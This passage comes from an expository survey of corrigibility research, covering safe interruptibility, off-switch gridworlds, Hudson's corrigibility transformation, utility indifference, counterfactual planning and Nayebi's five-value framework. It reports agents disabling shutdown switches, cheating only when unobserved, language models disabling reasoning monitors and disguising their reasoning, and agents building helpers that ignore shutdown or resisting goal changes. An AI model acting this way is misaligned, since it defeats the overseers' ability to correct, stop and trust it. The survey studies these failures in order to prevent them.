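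Interruptions can get in the way of this exploration, because a robot that the supervisor stopped on every trip would never find out what lay beyond. Orseau and Armstrong therefore limit the probability that pressing the button has any effect, and let the limit rise towards 1. They prove, for example, that a limit of 1 − c/log t allows enough exploration, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1, a press would still have about a 7% chance of failing after a million steps. A smaller c would make the button more reliable but slow the agent's exploration. The guarantee does not cover a button that must work every time from the first day.

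The result also depends on how programmers represent the interruption. As *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains, Q-learning is safely interruptible if the interruption overrides the agent's action. If the robot instead chooses to walk on but its surroundings hold it in place, walking on really is worth 5 on average, so Q-learning will prefer the detour too. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes an agent with a table of Q-values that goes out of its way to disable the button when interruptions during training reduce its reward.

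Another difficulty arises when several agents learn together, because stopping one changes the others' rewards. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that discarding interrupted observations solves this in its model, provided the agents can tell which observations were interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted experience can itself introduce a bias in other settings.

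### Ignoring interruptions has a price

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any case where the action an agent carries out differs from the one it chose. They tested four algorithms in a small world where an agent could do a task in simulation or in reality. Cheating earned one point more than honest work in either place. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first simulated its policy and, if it cheated, forced it to abort with a 3-point penalty.

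Q-learning and the altered Sarsa chose reality and tried to cheat, so the supervisor caught them every time. In all 100 training runs, an evolution strategy, which searches directly for policies that earn more reward, learned to work honestly in the simulation and cheat in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that earned less reward were preferable, because their failures made the flaw in the reward obvious.

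In the off-switch world from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an agent can take a direct path, where it may be stopped, or make a detour to disable the switch. In the version that *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses, the agent has an even chance of being stopped on the direct path, which earns 42 points if it gets through, while the detour earns 38. Langlois and Everitt found the same division between learning rules in a version of this world. Q-learning and the altered Sarsa left the switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to disable it.

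However, the algorithms that left the switch alone failed another test. The agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and the altered Sarsa drank it because they did not account for the difference between the actions they chose and the actions they then took. The other two algorithms avoided it. Designers can get the right behaviour in both tests if they specify which disturbances count as interruptions and which as facts about the world, but they have to identify the harmful disturbances in advance.

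### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026; first released October 2025) changes the reward instead of the update formula. The method takes almost any goal and constructs a version that gives the agent no reason to resist correction.

The developers first let the agent refuse updates without penalty. An update may be a shutdown or a change of goal, and it must come through a channel the developers designated. Every action has two versions, one that accepts any update sent while the agent is acting and one that refuses it.

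For each action, the agent then predicts how much total reward it would earn under the original goal if it refused all updates. The developers pay it this predicted amount immediately, whether it accepts or refuses, and add a small bonus δ for accepting:

reward = Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts.

Finally, the agent pursues this reward myopically, meaning it considers only the reward for its current action. A myopic agent has no reason to protect its goal for the future. It can still plan well, because the prediction it is rewarded for already accounts for long-term results.

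In the parcel example, with a bonus of 1, the values are as follows.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Route past the supervisor, refuse to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Route past the supervisor, agree to stop | 5 | 11 |
| Detour, refuse to stop | 7 | 7 |
| Detour, agree to stop | 7 | 8 |

The robot takes the direct route and stops when told to. It has no reason to provoke the supervisor, because it gets the bonus for agreeing even if nobody stops it. If it later finds a way to make the route worth 20, the route's values become 20 and 21, so it still agrees to stop. A fixed payment for shutting down lacks this property, which is why the delivery agent went back to jamming its button after learning a better routing method.

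### What Hudson proves

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if a guarantee that it will survive designated updates would never change which actions are best. The transformation makes any goal corrigible in this sense, as long as the goal doesn't assign value to which goal the agent has. The definition covers only resistance to correction, so an agent with a corrigible goal could still deceive its principal for reasons other than avoiding correction.

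The main theorem also shows that, until someone requests an update, the transformed agent does as well on the original goal as an agent pursuing that goal directly. This assumes that outcomes depend on what the agent does and not on which goal it has. Under the same assumption, no other corrigible goal can lead to better performance on the original goal.

The agent also has no incentive to avoid an override that stops it partway through an action. It gains nothing by altering its goal or the program that predicts its reward, because it receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out. Hudson shows that this protection holds even if the agent has learned to value the reward itself, as long as it is still myopic.

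The proofs leave some problems for engineers to solve. If the robot could disable the supervisor's radio without losing any reward, it would have no reason to prefer leaving the radio alone, so developers must attach at least a small penalty to every means of blocking updates. An extension of the method penalises the creation of incorrigible agents, but developers must already know which actions create them. The agent may also do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop.

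### Experiments with the transformation

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in two gridworlds. In one, the agent had to cross a tile that triggered a shutdown request 90% of the time, unless the agent had disabled the tile by pushing a button. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown 89% of the time in one set-up and 92% in another, close to the maximum possible. Under four other training methods, the rate was always below 10%. Agents that could not refuse shutdown pushed the button in 62.5% and 79.7% of runs, so removing the option to refuse led them to block the request instead. All the agents had first trained on demonstrations of refusing shutdown, which probably made the other methods look worse.

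The other gridworld avoids this problem because the initial training reinforced accepting and refusing equally. Agents earned reward for picking fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit usually triggered an update that made the agent pick only ripe fruit. Ordinary agents accepted the update in about 5% of test episodes, while agents with the transformed goal accepted it in 95% to 98%. A large bonus for receiving the update worked almost as well where fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74% where fruit was scarce.

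Hudson also gave three language models 64 programming tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating. The prompt told them to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected cheating. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average. A prompt describing the transformed goal reduced the rate of disabling to 1%, while the rate of cheating stayed at about 90%.

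That reduction is weak evidence for the method, because the new prompt told the models not to disable the monitor and they may simply have followed that instruction. The drop in their attempts to disguise their reasoning, from about 17% to 0.1%, is more informative, since the prompt did not directly forbid disguise. But the prompt also told the models to act as if they were going to disable the monitor, which would have made disguise pointless. Hudson did not train any language model on the transformed reward.

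### An agent that foresees interruption

A robot with a world model could predict that its supervisor will stop it half the time. If it plans to maximise the reward it actually expects, it will value the route at 5 and take the detour, even if Q-learning trained its other estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove a version of their result for an idealised planner that can learn any deterministic, computable environment, but they count interruptions as part of the agent and leave them out of the environment it learns about. In *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, an essay on the transformation, Hudson objects that this relies on the agent not fully understanding its situation. A capable robot could learn about its supervisor and its off switch the same way it learns about doors.

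The transformation allows the agent to know all of this, but the agent must also believe that refusing would succeed. Suppose the robot expects that, if it refused to stop, the supervisor would cut its power 80% of the time. Its predicted reward for taking the route and refusing is then 10 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 6. The detour is still worth 7, so the robot takes it even under the transformed goal. Hudson's remedy is to ask for a prediction that assumes the refusal succeeds.

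To keep such predictions accurate, developers have to let the agent refuse some real updates during training. Hudson conjectures that the frequency of these refusals could fall to zero over time, but has not proved it. Orseau and Armstrong's unreliable button has a similar purpose, since their agent also needs to experience what happens when nobody stops it. Letting a correction fail does little harm in a gridworld, but could do a lot of harm if the agent acts in the world while it learns.

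### From tables to neural networks

Neither method requires giving up neural networks. Developers can use Q-learning to train a network, as DeepMind did for agents that played Atari games, but the proof of safe interruptibility no longer applies. Changing one estimate in a table does not affect the others, but a network's estimates share weights, so experience of interruptions elsewhere could lower the estimate for the route past the supervisor.

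Developers of language models also rarely use Q-learning. A commenter on Hudson's essay points out that they mostly use policy gradients, which work better when there are very many possible actions. These methods adjust the policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. In the parcel example, the route actually earns 5 on average and the detour earns 7, so an ordinary policy gradient would favour the detour.

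The transformation fits current practice better. Developers can add a second output to the network to predict the reward for refusing, and use the prediction in an ordinary policy-gradient update. A wrong prediction doesn't affect the choice between accepting and refusing, because both versions of an action use the same prediction, but it can still make the detour look better than the route. In the first gridworld, 2 of the 64 networks trained on the transformed reward pushed the button to block designated shutdown requests.

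### When training produces a different goal

Hudson's theorems describe an agent that pursues the transformed goal, but gradient descent may produce an agent that pursues something else. Training rewards the agent for accepting updates at every step and never rewards it for giving something up to avoid them. Hudson expects this to encourage corrigible behaviour even in models that don't pursue a coherent goal, and suggests that myopia may be the default because an agent has to learn long-term goals. Hudson acknowledges that nobody can be certain what changes inside a neural network. A language model that has learned from human writing may already have some long-term aims before this training.

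The proofs also assume that the agent follows causal decision theory, which means it judges an action only by what that action causes. A myopic agent that doesn't follow this theory might reason that its later selves will think as it does, and give up some reward now because they would do the same for it. Hudson considers this assumption one of the method's biggest theoretical limitations, and knows of no robust way to train an agent to follow causal decision theory.

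Later training with an ordinary reward could also erode the result, so developers would have to use the transformed reward there too. For an agent that learns while in use, Hudson says every update must come through a designated channel, because otherwise the agent could gain by avoiding updates.

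## Keeping the goal in a part that learning cannot change

Training a neural network for one skill can weaken its deference because both depend on the same weights. An obvious remedy is to put the agent's goal in a program that learning cannot change, while its world model, which predicts what will happen and what its actions will cause, keeps learning. Developers would still have to write a goal that gives the agent no reason to resist correction, and write it in terms that keep their meaning as the world model changes.

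### Utility indifference

One long-standing candidate is a goal that makes the agent indifferent to correction. The Arbital entry *Utility indifference* considers an agent with a switch that replaces one goal with another. The agent should want to preserve the switch and its effect, even if the agent can modify itself, but should not want to cause or prevent the switch's use. A LessWrong entry on *utility indifference* credits Stuart Armstrong with posing the problem and making the first proposal, which did not solve it.

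Soares and colleagues set five criteria for an agent with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It has an incentive to build helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. U_N is the utility function for the normal task, and U_S is one that rewards shutting down. They combine the two as follows, where a is the agent's first action:

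U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody presses it

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The first part of f adds the value the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second part subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. Each action therefore has the same expected value whether or not someone presses the button.

For the delivery agent, leaving the button alone is worth 10 and jamming it is worth 9 in both cases, so the agent leaves it alone. If it discovers a better routing method, the values become 20 and 19, and it still leaves the button alone. A fixed compensation of 10 stopped working at this point, but f rises with the value of the agent's work. Hudson's transformation also compensates the agent for what it would have earned without the correction, but it does so before the action and adds a bonus for accepting.

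Soares and colleagues prove that their agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not accept even a tiny loss in its normal task to change the chance of a press. Until someone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that believes nobody will. It fails two of the criteria because it acts on this belief, and a third because of the utility added to offset a press.

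### Helpers that ignore the button

Soares and colleagues imagine the agent starting a construction project and writing the software for its heavy machinery. The agent could make the machinery stop when someone presses the button, but this takes slightly more work. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Machinery obeys the button | Machinery ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Normal task, no press | 10 | 10.01 |
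| U_S after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Payment f | 10 | 1,010.01 |
| Total after a press | 10 | 10.01 |

The agent chooses machinery that ignores the button because, if someone presses it, f compensates the agent for the whole loss of 1,000 under U_S. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent makes this choice however small the gain and however great the harm. When the agent rewrites its own code, it will also drop its shutdown behaviour if keeping it is even slightly inconvenient. A goal that gradient descent cannot change therefore offers little protection if the agent can build a successor that lacks the goal.

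They found this problem harder to fix than the other one, and they illustrate it with a coin toss. The agent earns 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. It could also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent values each action as if nobody will press the button, and with the arm in place the button stays unpressed only after heads, so it values building the arm at 10. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to doing something destructive after a bad outcome, so that its programmers would press the button.

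### Planning as if corrections had no effect

Koen Holtman, an independent researcher in the Netherlands, attributes the coin problem to the use of a conditional probability. The agent calculates how the coin is likely to land given that nobody presses the button, when it should calculate what would happen if a press had no effect. In that hypothetical case, the coin still lands tails half the time, so building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. Soares and colleagues had also suggested that this kind of reasoning might help.

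Holtman's 2019 safety layer adds a correction to the agent's utility function. He proves that it satisfies versions of the five criteria and one more, assuming, among other things, that the world is not hostile to the agent. In 2021, he proposed counterfactual planning, which is easier to understand. The agent learns an accurate world model but plans in an altered copy, where its present reward function stays in force no matter what anyone does to change it. According to Holtman, this produces agents equivalent to some built by indifference methods.

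In that copy, the delivery agent gains nothing by jamming the button, because pressing it does nothing. It also gains nothing from machinery that obeys the button, so counterfactual planning does not by itself solve the problem of helpers. An agent that plans as if nobody will stop it also has no reason to keep a crane in a position where stopping is safe. Soares and colleagues criticise Armstrong's version of indifference on similar grounds, because it makes the agent act on incorrect beliefs and take bad gambles.

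Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, calls the altered copy a "specifically incorrect" world model and suggests that regulators could require one in powerful AI systems that operate in markets. He describes a reinforcement learner in which one program updates the world model from past observations, another uses it to predict the reward from each possible action, and the agent picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The reward function is a separate program that outputs a number after each step, so the world model can improve without changing the reward function.

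The same design can include a filter, which Holtman compares to a compliance officer who blocks illegal proposals however profitable they are. An advertising system, for example, would list the adverts it could show. An expert system, which is a program of hand-written rules, would remove any that break the law, such as gambling adverts for minors, and the learned part would choose the most profitable of the rest. Holtman notes that companies routinely use such designs, although machine-learning researchers find hand-written rules unfashionable. Learning doesn't change the filter's rules, but they cover only what the people who wrote them anticipated, and someone has to supply the filter with an accurate description of each action.

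The philosopher Erez Firt applies the division to a whole system. A controller makes the decisions, and the reinforcement learners below it only solve the problems it gives them, so developers can replace a learner without needing the agent's agreement. Safety then depends on the controller detecting harmful solutions from learners that may understand the problem better than it does.

Holtman has also claimed that most model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a world model and plans with it, already produces corrigible agents because it approximates counterfactual planning. This is plausible if the planner treats its current reward function as fixed and its model leaves out the effects of correction. The parcel robot that could predict its supervisor's interruptions failed the second condition and took the detour. A model that learns from everything the agent observes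 will tend to include corrections unless designers deliberately leave them out.

### How much the proofs cover

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected in an online exchange that Holtman's 2019 paper used the word "corrigible" for a formal property that might match corrigible behaviour only in certain situations. Turner understood a corrigible agent to be one that somehow recognises that its motives may be flawed in ways it cannot fix, and defers to humans for that reason. He did not know how to begin formalising that, and doubted that one paper could have done so. He had read only the first pages and said he wasn't judging the paper's overall contribution.

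Holtman largely accepted the description. He said he had proved the properties he listed under the stated conditions, and did not claim to have formalised humility. He was offering a way to lower the risk, he added, because no mathematics could remove it entirely in a world with fallible people and hostile surroundings.

They disagreed more sharply about the button. Turner asked how an agent could distinguish a person pressing it from a rock falling on it if all it receives is a 0 or a 1. Holtman answered that any press should stop the agent, because he would rather accept an occasional accidental stop than rely on a learned detector in an emergency. This is sensible safety engineering, but it gives up most of what corrigibility adds to shutdownability. For example, an agent that always stops when the button is pressed may still persuade its operator not to press it.

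### Five values in a strict order

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to cover more of corrigibility by giving the agent several goals. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, first proves that no single reward of the ordinary kind can satisfy all five of the criteria set by Soares and colleagues in every environment where the agent can shut down, tamper with its reward, or reach catastrophes that the reward wrongly values. He then defines five separate scores, which he calls heads:

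- **Deference (U₁)** is +1 if the agent waits for approval before acting, and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
- **Switch access (U₂)** falls below 0 if the agent's action changes the predicted chance that the off switch will work.
- **Truthfulness (U₃)** is +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
- **Caution (U₄)** falls below 0 if the action changes how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals, which is a way of detecting irreversible steps.
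- **Task (U₅)** measures ordinary usefulness and can never exceed a limit B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum, α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with weights that decrease from first to last. The gaps must be large enough to stop lower goals from outweighing higher ones:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B / |c|) α₅

Here |c| is the smallest penalty for an irreversible step. If B is 1 and |c| is 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all three conditions.

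Theorem 1 concerns a single-round game in which the agent can act at once and disable the off switch, wait for the human's decision, or shut itself down. Neither player sees the full situation. Nayebi proves that every optimal agent with these values waits, leaves the switch as it was, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum. Within those limits, it does the task as well as it can. The result holds even if the human makes mistakes.

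The theorem follows mostly from the definitions. It shows that an agent waits if waiting earns more than anything else could, which is useful to know but not surprising. Acting without approval also counts as a failure, so an agent that takes a thousand small steps an hour would need a thousand approvals, or a person who approves steps in batches and checks them less carefully.

Corrigibility of this kind doesn't guarantee good results. Nayebi proves that an agent can do harm on average even if it meets the criteria, and can do good while breaking them. To show that his agent benefits people in the single-round game, he must add the assumptions that Carey and Everitt made, including that the human is vigilant.

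### When the agent has to learn its values

Nobody can write an exact program for truthfulness or irreversibility in the real world, so developers would have to train some of the heads. Nayebi proposes, for example, scoring a language model's truthfulness with a measure of factual accuracy that looks up sources. But a learned head makes mistakes in its scores, and putting the heads in a strict order doesn't correct those mistakes.

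Suppose deference has a weight of 100, and the lower goals together can gain at most 10 from disobedience. A perfect deference head would rate obeying 1 point above disobeying. A head with an error of up to e could rate obeying e too low and disobeying e too high, which would shrink the difference to 1 − 2e. If e is 0.1, the difference times the weight is still at least 80, so the agent obeys. If e is 0.48, it could fall to 4, and a gain of 10 from the lower goals would outweigh it.

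Obedience loses its advantage once the error reaches 0.45. If developers raised the weight to 1,000, obedience would still win by 40 to 10 at an error of 0.48. Above 0.5, however, the head may score disobedience higher than obedience, and a larger weight would then strengthen the agent's preference for disobeying.

Nayebi turns this idea into a bound. For a single round, the chance that the agent fails to defer, lies or takes an irreversible step is at most

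C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model),

where ε_model is the largest error in the learned total score and ε_ctrl is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one. C depends on the gaps between the weights, and for the example weights it comes to 3.2. If both errors are 0.002, the chance of failure is at most 3.2%.

The abstract describes the heads as accurate to within a mean-squared error, but the theorems require a limit on the error for every possible history. A network can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about one unusual request. A capable planner makes this problem worse because it looks for actions with high scores, and some of the highest scores may be mistakes.

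### Theorem 3 over many rounds

Theorem 3 extends the bound to T rounds, with a discount γ that makes each round count for less than the one before:

P(failure) ≤ [ε_ctrl + 4ε_model / (1 − γ)] × C_Δ × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

C_Δ again depends on the weights. It is finite only if each of three safety margins, which measure the gaps between the weights, exceeds 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where the task's weight is multiplied by B before summing.

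This condition requires γ to be below 1/11, because the inequalities limit the smallest margin to at most a fifth of that sum. The agent must value a reward in the next round at less than an eleventh of the same reward now, which makes it nearly myopic. Widening the gaps when γ is larger, as Nayebi suggests, can't raise this limit because wider gaps also increase the sum.

With γ that small, the last factor grows more than elevenfold with every extra round. At γ = 0.05, five rounds multiply the error by 168,421. The theorem bounds the probability of failure, as the paper claims, but for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, the bound would be far above 100% unless the errors were almost zero.

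Theorem 3 has two other parts. The first represents gradual loss of control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If the agent commits no failure, the chance that the meter rises above λ is at most exp(−λ²/2T). Over ten rounds, that still allows up to a 96% chance that it rises above 0.9. The second part guarantees a net benefit to people, but only if every safe history is worth at least B. Since no task can be worth more than B, the agent would have to achieve the maximum every time, and the permitted error would then be zero.

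The theorem also covers agents that create other agents, a case utility indifference failed to handle. Nayebi defines the "spawn" action so that every new agent inherits the same five values. This works for copies made through that action, but software for a crane might not count as a new agent. In that case, only the switch-access and caution heads would discourage the agent from making the software ignore the button.

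### Protecting the values from change

In a version for a January 2026 workshop, Nayebi says that developers would hard-code the five values in practice. He also adds a penalty to the caution head for when the agent changes its values or weights, or gets a person to change them. The penalty is relative to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is not penalised if its developers were going to change the values anyway.

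That penalty could conflict with corrigibility as Soares and colleagues define it. Suppose the agent notices that its truthfulness head fails to penalize a certain kind of misleading answer. Reporting this would probably lead the developers to change the head, and the agent would have caused the change. The truthfulness head penalizes false statements but not silence, so the agent may do better by saying nothing. A rule that blocks every change the agent influences protects the goal from erosion but also makes it harder to correct.

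The workshop version also claims less about practical use than the 2025 paper, which called the framework implementable and suggested a measure for each head in current language models. The workshop version says that the results don't depend on the architecture and are not a ready-made solution for those models.

### What nobody can check, and what they can

An attacker might replace the values, so Nayebi asks whether anyone could inspect a modified agent and determine whether it will ever violate corrigibility. No program can do this for every agent and environment. The proof uses an agent that stays idle while it runs some other program and violates corrigibility only if that program finishes. A program that could check every such agent could therefore determine whether any given program eventually finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

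The result rules out a checker that works for every agent, but particular agents may still be easy to verify. A thermostat's controller, for example, has so few states that engineers can examine them all. Nayebi concludes that developers must restrict the kinds of agents they build, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on detecting and responding to failures. He thinks people are unlikely to accept the restriction. However, an alternative to deep learning might be attractive because it imposed such a restriction.

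Nayebi therefore limits the check to a certain number of steps. He argues that a randomised program can determine in a reasonable time whether an agent could misbehave within that limit, provided the limit does not grow too quickly with the size of the agent and its environment. The developer could also prove the result to a regulator without disclosing the model's weights or users' data. Nayebi says that such limits match today's adversarial tests, which run to thousands of tokens (the pieces of words that language models process).

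The certificate covers nothing after step H, so an agent that first misbehaves at step H + 1 would pass. It also requires the probability of misbehaviour up to step H to be exactly zero. A checker that samples runs cannot distinguish zero from one in a billion, so in practice it would provide a statistical bound, as ordinary testing does. As with ordinary testing, this bound stops applying if the agent keeps learning, unless the check also simulates that learning.

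### A fixed goal in a changing world model

All these designs share a weakness that would remain even if the mathematics were perfect. A goal has to refer to something, such as the supervisor, the off switch or a true statement, and the agent uses its world model to identify these things. If learning changes the model, the goal can come to mean something else without any change to its code.

Suppose a warehouse robot has a fixed rule to stop whenever feature 12 of its world model is high. When the developers wrote the rule, feature 12 was high if the supervisor had asked the robot to stop, either aloud or by radio. As the robot learns to predict people better, its model begins to represent speech and radio messages separately, and feature 12 comes to respond only to speech. The robot then ignores requests to stop sent by radio, even though the rule has not changed.

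The meaning can also shift because the world changes. If the rule identifies the supervisor by a staff account, and the company later shares that account with contractors, the robot will obey the contractors. Separation can protect the instruction to obey without ensuring that the robot obeys the right people. Max Harms's worry about the link between an agent's concept of its principal and the actual people applies here as much as in deep learning.

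Even "shut down" is hard to define. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it is told to shut down halfway through constructing a building. Stopping every machine at once might endanger people nearby, but dismantling the unfinished work might require parts of the agent to stay active for days. A fixed definition written before the agent learned to build anything would probably not cover this case.

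Designers have a few ways to limit the problem:

- **They can tie the goal to a physical signal.** This is Holtman's approach to the button. The voltage on a wire doesn't change its meaning when the world model improves, but no wire carries a signal for "the agent is manipulating me".
- **They can freeze the concepts that the goal uses.** The supervisor would then stay the same in the model, but the frozen part could not learn about new staff or new ways of giving instructions.
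- **They can update the link as the model learns.** People would check whether the goal still picks out the right things. The link would then be something the agent learns, and could erode like anything else.

Holtman also recommends keeping the agent in conditions like those its developers tested it in. Turner objected that this won't work for a general AI, since nobody can stop the rest of the world from changing. In reply, Holtman gave the example of a paperclip-making agent that would stay in its factory, behind physical barriers, while its owners tried to keep radically new technology out. He accepted that neither measure would be perfect. He advised against building an agent that rebuilds its whole way of reasoning. That may be good advice, but by giving it he concedes that his guarantees don't cover the agents that learn the most.

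### Separation inside a neural network

Developers may be able to get some separation within deep learning. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. A technique called gradient routing lets developers decide which weights each kind of example may change. The training program calculates the usual adjustments, then sets to zero those for weights the example may not change.

The toy network from earlier had a programming skill of 2a − b and a deference of a + 3b, with both weights starting at 1. Training it for skill lowered deference from 4 to 3.9. If developers let skill training change only a, the same step raises a to 1.2 and leaves b at 1. Skill then rises to 1.4 instead of 1.5, and deference rises to 4.2.

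But if deference had been 3b − a, this step would have lowered it from 2 to 1.8, even though b never changed. Protecting b keeps deference safe only if deference depends on b alone. In a real network, each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so the protected weights receive different inputs whenever earlier layers learn something. The warehouse robot has the same problem on a larger scale.

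The unprotected weights may also learn to counteract the protected ones. If ignoring a request to stop earns more reward, gradient descent can strengthen unprotected weights that cancel the protected weights' signal to defer. Developers would also need to know which examples affect deference before they could route them, and experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that this is hard to predict from the subject of the data.

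A stricter separation would put the protected part after the network, as in Holtman's filter. A fixed program could read the stop signal directly and block every action once the signal arrived, so no change to the network's weights could override the block. To enforce anything subtler than a stop signal, the program would need a description of what an action would do, and if that description comes from the network, further learning can change it.

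## Checking each change before it is accepted

A fixed goal can lose its meaning as the rest of the agent learns. Instead of fixing the goal, developers could let any part of the agent change, but accept each change only after it passes a check. How much this guarantees depends on whether the agent does the checking itself, a program requires a proof, or people run a statistical test.

### An agent that helps to repair itself

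In 2017, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a sufficiently corrigible agent will tend to become more corrigible. An agent with only a rough idea of what its principal wants can still work out that the principal would prefer it to have a better idea, so it will help to correct its own mistakes and try to build successors that understand the principal better. An agent with a slightly wrong copy of human values has no reason to fix the copy, because it judges the copy by those same values. It would defend the error and pass it on to its successors. Christiano concluded that developers don't need to make an agent perfectly corrigible, as long as it starts within a "broad basin of attraction" around corrigibility.

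Max Harms built his proposal around the same idea. In the debate Liron Shapira hosted, Harms described an agent that discovers that certain prompts would make it try to take over the world. Nobody has used such a prompt on it yet, so it still wants to be correctable, and it reports the discovery to its developers as a flaw to fix. Harms also thinks such an agent would avoid the helper problem that defeated utility indifference, because its aim of keeping its principal in control would give it a reason to make its helpers obey the principal too.

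The idea is almost untested. As of his October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms knew of no benchmarks, training runs or papers that tested it in practice.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubts that being close to corrigible is enough. He imagines an agent that always does what its supervisor wants, except that it will not cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. The exception would almost never matter, so the agent would pass nearly any test of obedience. But it would resist its supervisor's attempts to remove the exception, because without it the agent might one day cause the frogs' extinction. Christiano's argument therefore needs a definition of "nearly corrigible" that excludes this agent. Byrnes thinks finding one would be very useful.

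### Which agents keep their goals

An agent can be trusted to check its own changes only if it aims to keep its current goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) shows that whether an agent has this aim depends on how it evaluates the future.

Suppose the delivery agent's utility ranges from 0 to 1, and it expects 0.7 if it doesn't change itself. It could also rewrite its utility function to give every outcome a 1. It would then have no reason to deliver anything, and delivering nothing scores 0 under its original function.

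| Type of agent | How it judges the future | Value of carrying on | Value of rewriting its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 0.7 | 1 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming its behaviour won't change | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, foreseeing how its behaviour will change | 0.7 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent sees no difference between rewriting its goal and keeping it, so it may rewrite it at any time or never. The realistic agent is the only one of the three with a reason to keep its goal unchanged.

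But a realistic agent protects a bad goal as firmly as a good one, even when its principal tries to change it. Goal preservation helps corrigibility only if the agent's goal already includes accepting correction.

### Lessons whose effects nobody can foresee

The realistic agent knows what the rewrite would do. Byrnes objects that an agent can't know this about most of what it learns, because it has to have a thought to find out how that thought affects its goals. If its goals have changed by then, it no longer wants to change them back.

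In Byrnes's example, an agent studies psychology to serve its supervisor better. It learns how much she loves her best friend and, because it tends to adopt her attitudes, comes to care about him too. Then it wonders what would happen if she tried to hurt him, and decides to help her with everything except that. The agent has stopped being corrigible, although each step grew out of its wish to serve her. Byrnes admits that the story is made up and treats the agent like a person, but he thinks the argument for the basin rests on the same kind of story.

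Another researcher replied that an intelligent agent will know how to keep its goals stable. A toddler surrounded by buttons that scramble the brain would press them, but an adult who knew what they did would not. Byrnes answered that an agent might become dangerous before it learns to keep its goals stable. The drift that researchers have measured in neural networks doesn't settle the disagreement, because those networks were not acting to prevent it.

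Byrnes also suggested letting an earlier copy of the agent review the later version and undo its changes. The earlier copy's goals would not have shifted, but it might not understand the later version.

### Repairs that only hide a fault

Jeremy Gillen objected in the debate that repeatedly finding and patching ways in which an agent is not corrigible is a poor engineering method for this problem. Harms, drawing on Gillen's notes, contrasted it with repairing an engine. Engineers can usually find the cause of a grinding noise because they know what the engine's parts do and what stresses they are under, whereas developers may have no idea why an AI misbehaves. They might add training examples that discourage the behaviour, but the next test would look better whether this removed the fault or merely stopped it from showing.

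Harms has since accepted much of this criticism. He now expects the visible signs of trouble to disappear long before the agent is reliably corrigible, unless researchers have a much better theory of how minds work. He has also withdrawn the basin metaphor, because two agents can be almost equally corrigible but built very differently. He suggests, without offering evidence, that neural networks might come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it. The last improvement would then require a new architecture and an almost entirely new mind, rather than a series of small repairs.

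He also found a serious mistake in his own mathematics. He had proposed that a corrigible agent should maximise its principal's power, which in simplified form he defined as

power = E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))].

Here v and v′ are two sets of values, drawn at random from those a person might have. The outcome f(x, y) is what the agent brings about when the person's real values are x and their actions express y, and v(…) scores that outcome by the values v. The formula compares the score when the person's actions express v with the score when they express v′. The difference was meant to measure how much the person's choices matter.

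Suppose a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 1 to them and the wrong one is worth 0. The agent could also do something terrible that is worth −10 to anyone. An agent that always serves the drink the person asks for scores 0 when v and v′ match and 1 − 0 = 1 when they differ, for an average of 0.5. A second agent serves the drink only when the request conflicts with what the person wants, and otherwise does the terrible thing. It scores −10 − (−10) = 0 when v and v′ match and 1 − (−10) = 11 when they differ, for an average of 5.5. Because people usually ask for what they want, the second agent would nearly always do the terrible thing.

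Harms came across the problem while working on a toy example. No other researcher who had read his work seemed to have noticed it, though he says few had examined the mathematics. He has abandoned the formula. Any design that relies on experts to check a definition of corrigibility before the agent adopts it runs the same risk that they will miss a flaw.

### Requiring a proof

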